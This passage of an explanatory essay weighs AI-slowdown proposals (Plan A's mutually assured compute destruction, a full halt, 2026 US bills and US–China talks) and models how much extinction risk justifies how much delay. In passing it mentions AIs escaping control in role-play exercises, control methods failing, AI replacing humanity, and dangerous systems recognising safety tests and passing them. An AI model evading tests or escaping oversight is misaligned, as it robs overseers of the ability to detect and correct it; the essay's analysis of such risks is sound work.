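To prevent this, the plan has each country build its new data centres where the other can seize or destroy them. In the scenario, the American data centres are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones are in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

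Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would deter a country from punishing the other for breaking the deal. If the United States broke it, China could destroy the American data centres only by sacrificing its own. It would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, that would mean wrecking most of the physical economy of both countries.

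Kokotajlo replied that the threat is meant to have serious consequences if carried out, so that nobody would use it over a trade dispute. A government that was terrified enough would still act. If it was not that frightened, perhaps researchers had made real progress on alignment, and the world would at least have had several extra years to prepare. This reply assumes governments would judge the danger correctly, but Kokotajlo thinks misjudging it is the most likely way for Plan A to end in disaster.

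Davidson suggests the opposite approach, in which governments stop new data centres and chip factories from being built and let algorithms improve slowly. If the deal then collapsed, the countries would need years to build up their computing power. This approach would also be easier to reverse, because governments could allow more data centres later but would find it very hard to give up existing ones.

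Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative but still prefers more chips, partly because the safest AI designs may be inefficient. If a model that reasons in readable English needs ten times as much computing power as one that doesn't, a world with plenty of chips could still run it. He also thinks new kinds of algorithm are more likely than larger models to make the methods for controlling AI fail. Davidson agrees that the extra chips have real safety benefits and is unsure which approach is safer, but he leans towards starting with his own.

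He points out that the collapse of Plan A matters less to people who are already very pessimistic. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can't make things much worse. But if there would be no explosion without a deal, and only a 10% chance of extinction, Plan A could create the danger it was designed to avoid. Someone who shares Erdil's doubts about an intelligence explosion has a good reason to reject this part of the plan, even if they support other ways of slowing AI.

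### Why not stop completely?

Plan S, the complete halt, avoids some of these problems. The AI Futures Project's preferred version would, for at least three to five years, stop companies from making AI more capable, then let them continue much more slowly than under Plan A.

The group's main objection to a halt is that it would probably not last. If Plan A collapsed after three years, researchers would have spent that time studying better AI systems and using them for safety work. If Plan S collapsed after three years, they would have had the same extra time but much less help from AI. Under Plan A, the public projects can also go fast enough to stay ahead of any hidden one. Under a halt, a hidden project would slowly catch up, and people would get far fewer of AI's benefits.

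Supporters of Plan S think it would be easier to get right. Its rule would be that nobody trains a more powerful AI until there is very wide agreement that it is safe. Plan A asks regulators to make difficult judgements about dozens of companies for years, and its ceiling allows AI systems that some critics consider too dangerous. Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that people who are very worried about regulators making mistakes should choose Plan S.

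He would consider switching to a halt if it turned out to be politically easier and more stable than Plan A. One of his co-authors thinks the two plans would be about equally good if there were very little risk of the deal collapsing. Even then, the co-author would want to build superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years, because a world without it would still face pandemics, nuclear war and hidden AI projects.

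Even people who take a halt seriously mostly see it as temporary. The founders' claim that nobody can prevent full automation is a reason to plan for how a halt would end, but it does not rule out having one.

### The politics in late 2026

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists common criticisms of the plan, starting with the claims that America would never agree to it and that China wouldn't either.

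Kokotajlo thinks China may currently believe that time is on its side. He expects it to become more interested in a deal if it realises it won't catch up. He guesses that the United States would be harder to persuade, because a country in the lead is more likely to think things are fine and it should keep going. But he thinks people in Washington are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. His example is the Trump administration, which went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a stop to the deployment of one of Anthropic's models.

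Some of the pressure for a slowdown now comes from the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter from employees of AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

Amodei set out the details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, while the AI Futures Project had suggested about nine months. Amodei opposes a general pause.

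Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin small ones. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. But a compulsory wait before using the strongest models for research would set back the leading companies more than anyone else, so self-interest does not fully explain why their leaders would ask for one.

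By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to the AI Futures Project's ideas because it would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

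None of the three is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, AI could have taken over most AI research by then. If Erdil's forecast is right, an 18-month delay would hardly matter.

Talks between the United States and China have produced even fewer enforceable commitments. In September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said that AI should always remain under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans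 involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Plan A would require both countries to declare their chips and admit each other's inspectors, and neither has publicly offered to do that. In the AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises, players representing the two governments have often agreed to shut down their data centres. They usually did so only after an AI had escaped or something else had gone badly wrong, and by then it was generally too late.

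## How much risk is worth how much delay

If the American and Chinese governments could slow AI down, whether they should would depend partly on how much danger a delay would remove and partly on how people weigh that danger against what would be lost by waiting. Barnett and Kokotajlo give opposite advice, but Barnett's examples suggest that neither is far more willing than the other to risk human lives.

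### Barnett's two trades

Barnett says he would clearly accept a one-year delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in that decade.

These two examples show little about how much risk Barnett would tolerate. The first trade lowers the risk by ten percentage points for each year of delay, and the second by a tenth of a point, a hundred times less. Two people could agree with him about both and still disagree about almost every realistic policy, since most would fall in between.

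### The break-even point

The break-even risk reduction is how much a given delay must lower the chance of catastrophe to offset the harm the delay causes. The simplest way to calculate it is to count only people alive today and assume that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the number of deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent these deaths, delaying it by a year would lose the lives of about 0.76% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.76 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by 7.6 points.

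By this rule, the benefit of Barnett's first trade is about 13 times the harm, and the benefit of his second is less than a seventh of the harm. His own figure of nearly a billion deaths would raise the risk reduction needed to justify a ten-year delay to about 12 points, but it wouldn't change the verdict on either trade.

The assumption that AI would prevent every death is optimistic. The harm from waiting is proportional to the share of deaths AI would actually prevent.

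| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Break-even for one year | Break-even for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.76 points | 7.6 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 3.8 points |
| 25% | 0.19 points | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |

In the bottom row, even Barnett's second trade has a small net benefit. He can reject it only because he expects AI to transform medicine.

Counting lives also ignores how much longer the people AI saved would live. Suppose AI cured many diseases without stopping ageing, so that each person it saved lived ten more years. People would then lose an average of about 50 years each to extinction, the 40 they can expect now plus those ten. Measured in years of life, a ten-year delay would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by only about 1.5 percentage points. The break-even of 7.6 points makes sense only if AI would give the old about as many extra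 years as the young, which means ending ageing.

People who die during a delay also lose AI's benefits only if AI would have turned out well. Let p be the chance of extinction if AI arrives now, p′ the chance if it arrives after the delay, and s the share of today's people who live through the delay. Someone alive today survives with probability 1 − p in the first case and s(1 − p′) in the second. The two are equal when

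p − p′ = (1 − p)(1 − s)/s.

For a ten-year delay, s is about 0.924. The break-even point is then about 8 percentage points for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, 6.1 for someone who puts the chance at 25%, and 4.1 for someone who puts it at 50%. The break-even point falls as the estimated chance of extinction rises because people lose less by waiting for AI that is more likely to kill them.

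All these figures are based on the assumption that 620 million certain deaths are as bad as a 7.6% chance that everyone dies. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the same assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), since each person faces the same chance of dying either way. But he notes that many people instinctively consider extinction worse, and they would accept a longer delay.

### Plan A's ten years

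In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control under current conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at 15% even with the plan. If both estimates were about extinction, Plan A would lower the risk by at least 35 percentage points, more than eight times the break-even figure.

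The two figures don't both measure extinction, because some people might survive a takeover. Combining Kokotajlo's estimate with Lifland's gives about a 25% chance of extinction without a slowdown. Even if every catastrophe under Plan A killed everyone, the plan would lower that chance to 15%, a reduction of ten points, compared with the 6.1 needed to break even. The plan is still worthwhile on these numbers, but by a much smaller margin.

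Barnett doesn't give a number for his "very low" chance of extinction. Suppose he means 2%. Plan A could then lower the risk by at most two percentage points, and the harm from a ten-year delay would be four times as large as that benefit. The longest delay worth accepting would be about two and a half years, and only if it removed the risk completely.

The same rule therefore leads to accepting Plan A with Kokotajlo's probabilities and rejecting it with Barnett's, even if both men value human life equally and are equally willing to take risks.

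Barnett could also accept a much higher estimate of the danger and still oppose the plan. If he put the chance of extinction at 25% but thought ten years of waiting would only lower it to 22%, the delay would do twice as much harm as good. He does doubt that waiting helps. If Davidson is right that the collapse of a deal could set off a faster intelligence explosion, a delay might even raise the risk.

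An argument for delay therefore has to show both that AI is dangerous and that the extra time would make it safer. The evidence for the second claim is thinner. Kokotajlo's 15% is a personal judgement. His hopes for the decade depend on getting trustworthy AI researchers partway through it, and nobody knows how likely that is.

### What Plan A would postpone

The break-even calculation assumes that a ten-year delay to superintelligence delays every medical benefit by ten years. Plan A's supporters expect to get many of those benefits sooner, from AI that is no better than the best human experts. Alexander expects a cancer cure by 2035, and he suggests in Astral Codex Ten that people will probably have conquered ageing by around 2040.

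Suppose a race would end all deaths from 2030, while under Plan A nothing would improve until 2035, when expert-level AI would start preventing half of all deaths. Plan A would then lead to about 310 million more deaths than the race in the first five years and 155 million more in the next five. Together, these equal 5.7% of today's population, compared with 7.6% if Plan A prevented no deaths in those ten years. If expert-level AI prevented nearly all deaths from 2035, the figure would be about 3.8%.

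Bostrom doubts that medicine would improve so quickly before superintelligence. New treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. This is a good reason to distrust the 2035 date. But a superintelligence would face some of the same delays, and in Bostrom's model death rates can fall as soon as one arrives.

Barnett's argument about MRI scanners also supports Plan A. If medical progress depends on factories, hospitals and supply chains as well as discoveries, an economy that nearly doubles every year could build that infrastructure during the 2030s, before anyone had a superintelligence. Most of the loss from delay would then come from the plan's early years, when it holds AI back the most.

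Delay also prolongs other risks that an aligned superintelligence might help prevent. Alexander mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing political systems. He worries little about these over five years, but the total risk grows with a longer delay. He thinks that if these risks were the only consideration, a delay of decades would be justified, but not one of centuries.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

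In a July interview, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described even Plan A as "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thinks the alternatives are worse. Bostrom rejects that comparison and thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease. The patient may still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today.

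His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any chance below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

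One reader on LessWrong thought the argument would appeal mainly to people willing to kill 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom replied that the model only shows what would maximise life expectancy, not what level of risk is acceptable. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, which Plan A offers.

His next model includes that choice. Safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying of other causes. Let p₀ be the initial chance of extinction, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

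t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if the result is negative. In other words, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19%.

He then adds other considerations one at a time. The table gives the best waiting times if research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

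| What the model includes | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also values each later year 3% less | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also makes life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also gives extra years diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

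The last row reflects that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. This reluctance makes people more cautious, but not dramatically.

In the first model, long waits make sense only when the danger is high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, launching immediately is best even at a 50% risk of extinction, because waiting barely lowers the risk. If research removes 90% a year, a wait of 1.7 years is enough.

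Kokotajlo's estimates roughly fit that situation. Lowering the risk from 50% to 15% over ten years means removing about 11% of the remaining risk each year. If both figures were probabilities of extinction, Bostrom's formula would give an optimal delay of about nine years, close to what Plan A proposes. If the initial chance of extinction were 25% and fell at the same rate, the optimal delay would be a little over three years.

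But these short waits depend heavily on Bostrom's assumption that everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That produces the right average lifespan, but it implies about 205 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, more than three times the real number. Most people die when they are old, so far fewer people would die during a delay of a few years than his model implies.

With the actual death rate of 0.76%, the risk at which people should launch falls from 19% to about 6%. At an initial risk of 20%, the best wait rises from eight months to about eleven years, and the three-year wait in the last example becomes about thirteen years. At 5%, people should still launch immediately. Bostrom's method therefore supports a delay as long as Plan A's at levels of risk well below Kokotajlo's, but supports no delay if Barnett is right about the danger.

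### When to pause

Bostrom also argues that the value of a delay depends on when it happens. Before anyone can build superintelligence, safety researchers must work with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once a superintelligent system is ready, they can study it directly and use it in their research. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and much less after that. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at this stage for a few months to a few years, and it can even be worth speeding up beforehand to reach it sooner.

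Plan A partly follows this advice, since it leaves most of the alignment work until AI has reached the expert-level ceiling. The main disagreement is over how long the most productive period lasts. Bostrom based the lengths of his stages on plausible assumptions, without measurements. Kokotajlo thinks researchers may have to start again more than once, so he expects progress to take much longer.

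In another version of Bostrom's model, people test the system to decide when to launch it. Each time research lowers the risk by a fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This is better than fixing a date in advance, and Plan A similarly lets the pause continue if alignment remains unsolved. But the model assumes that dangerous systems fail more often. If dangerous systems recognised the tests and passed them, people following the policy would launch sooner.

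Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. A temporary ban could become permanent. He thinks the least risky pause is one where the leading developer uses up its own lead on extra safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause can last only as long as the lead, and he thinks current leads are only a few months.

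In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and the paper's discussion of pausing just before launch is closer to Kokotajlo's position than to Barnett's.

### Who should want to wait

The effect of a delay differs greatly between people, which an average doesn't show. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, so a ten-year delay lowers their chance of living to see superintelligence by about 0.7 points. Someone old or ill enough to have a 5% chance of dying each year would lose about 40 points. Barnett's second trade is therefore good for the young person but terrible for the old or ill one.

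Bostrom adds that poor or unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Governments often give extra weight to helping people who are badly off, and he thinks that doing so here would usually favour a shorter delay. Many old people care about their grandchildren, but many young people care about their parents, so he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

Better medicine would reduce the conflict between generations. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive. A reader on LessWrong complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, though it could overturn his main conclusion. The omission is serious for anyone using his results to judge Plan A, because the plan's supporters expect expert-level AI to slow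 ageing like this during the delay.

### Riches and longer lives

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. His answer depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. He measures a person's wellbeing in a year, u, by their consumption, c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. The number γ measures risk aversion, and a higher γ means that each extra dollar adds less to a rich person's well-being.

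Jones sets ū using the value Americans place on their own lives. He takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. Suppose γ is 2 and today's average consumption is set to 1. Then u = 7 − 1/c, so a typical American's utility is 6 now, and unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7. They should therefore refuse to accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death in exchange for unlimited wealth.

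In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start. He says he made up these risks to illustrate the trade-off.

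In his second model, people face a single risk when they adopt AI, but AI can also lengthen their lives. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, the highest risk worth accepting for infinite consumption is below one in seven because people would keep getting 2% richer each year without AI.

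For anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than unlimited wealth does. Mechanize's founders promise both, but on Jones's figures only the medical benefits could justify a large risk. Barnett therefore chooses the stronger argument when he emphasises lives over goods. For the same reason, his case against Plan A would be much weaker if expert-level AI could provide most of the cures.

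Jones's limits measure something different from the break-even calculation. His model compares using AI with never using it, so a 29% limit does not mean that people should accept a 29% risk now if waiting ten years would lower it to 10%. He points out that it may be best to wait for as long as safety work keeps reducing the risk.

### People who do not exist yet

Counting future generations can change the answer by a factor of millions. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ could live there at once. Each second of delay in settling it would therefore lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

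Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, though the argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could delay progress by decades at most, which would waste only a tiny fraction of the galaxies' potential, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

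At that rate, a ten-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about a millionth of a percentage point, compared with 7.6 points when only people alive today count. The benefits of Barnett's second trade would then far outweigh the harms. Plan A would be worthwhile even on his low estimate of the danger, unless it had almost no effect on the risk or increased it.

Bostrom recognised in 2003 that people who care only about those already alive would have to give speed more weight, because a safe future would come too late for anyone who had died of old age. In 2026 he modelled this trade-off between speed and safety in detail.

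Barnett rejects the argument from future generations. He argues that an AI that killed everyone could go on to build its own civilisation and settle the galaxies, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth without intelligent life forever. He calls the AI case a catastrophe of replacement. In his view, it would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but the 10²³ future lives would not be lost, so people should weigh the danger of AI against its benefits to those same eight billion.

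This reply works only if the AI civilisation would be worth about as much as the human one it replaced. Bostrom defined existential risk to include both the destruction of intelligent life and anything that permanently and drastically limits its potential. A galaxy full of machines that felt nothing, or that suffered, could meet that definition. Barnett thinks people who expect AIs to have no feelings are wrongly treating biology as special.

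But he would need to be almost certain that an AI civilisation would have value. If there were even a 1% chance that it would be worthless, lowering the chance of replacement by one percentage point would lower the chance of losing everything by a hundredth of a point. By Bostrom's calculation, that would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years.

Barnett doubts that we can predict the very distant future, whether or not AIs have feelings. He notes that experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years. If AI will eventually run the world, a delay matters in the long run only if it permanently changes what kind of AI does so. Barnett considers it an extraordinarily strong claim that a delay would have that effect.

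This is a good reason to distrust calculations that multiply a tiny change in risk by 10²³. It is less convincing against Plan A, because the delay is meant to influence the values of the first superintelligences. If those systems could protect their values from change, the effect might last. Erdil doubts that anyone could lock in values for so long, and if he is right, Barnett's argument is much stronger.

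Jones found that caring more about the future can make people accept more risk. If AI halves the death rate, a planner who gives future generations nearly full weight should accept up to about a 90% chance of extinction, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones's model assumes that people who turn AI down never get another chance. Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion because he compared starting early with starting late, and future generations lose very little if people wait and still get AI later.

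People who care about the future might count only those born in the next 75 years, rather than everyone who might someday live in other galaxies. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that adds roughly 10 billion people to those alive today. Including them lowers the risk reduction needed to justify a ten-year delay from 7.6 percentage points to about 3.4. A reduction that large is impossible if the total risk is only 2%, but Kokotajlo's risk estimates are well above 3.4%.
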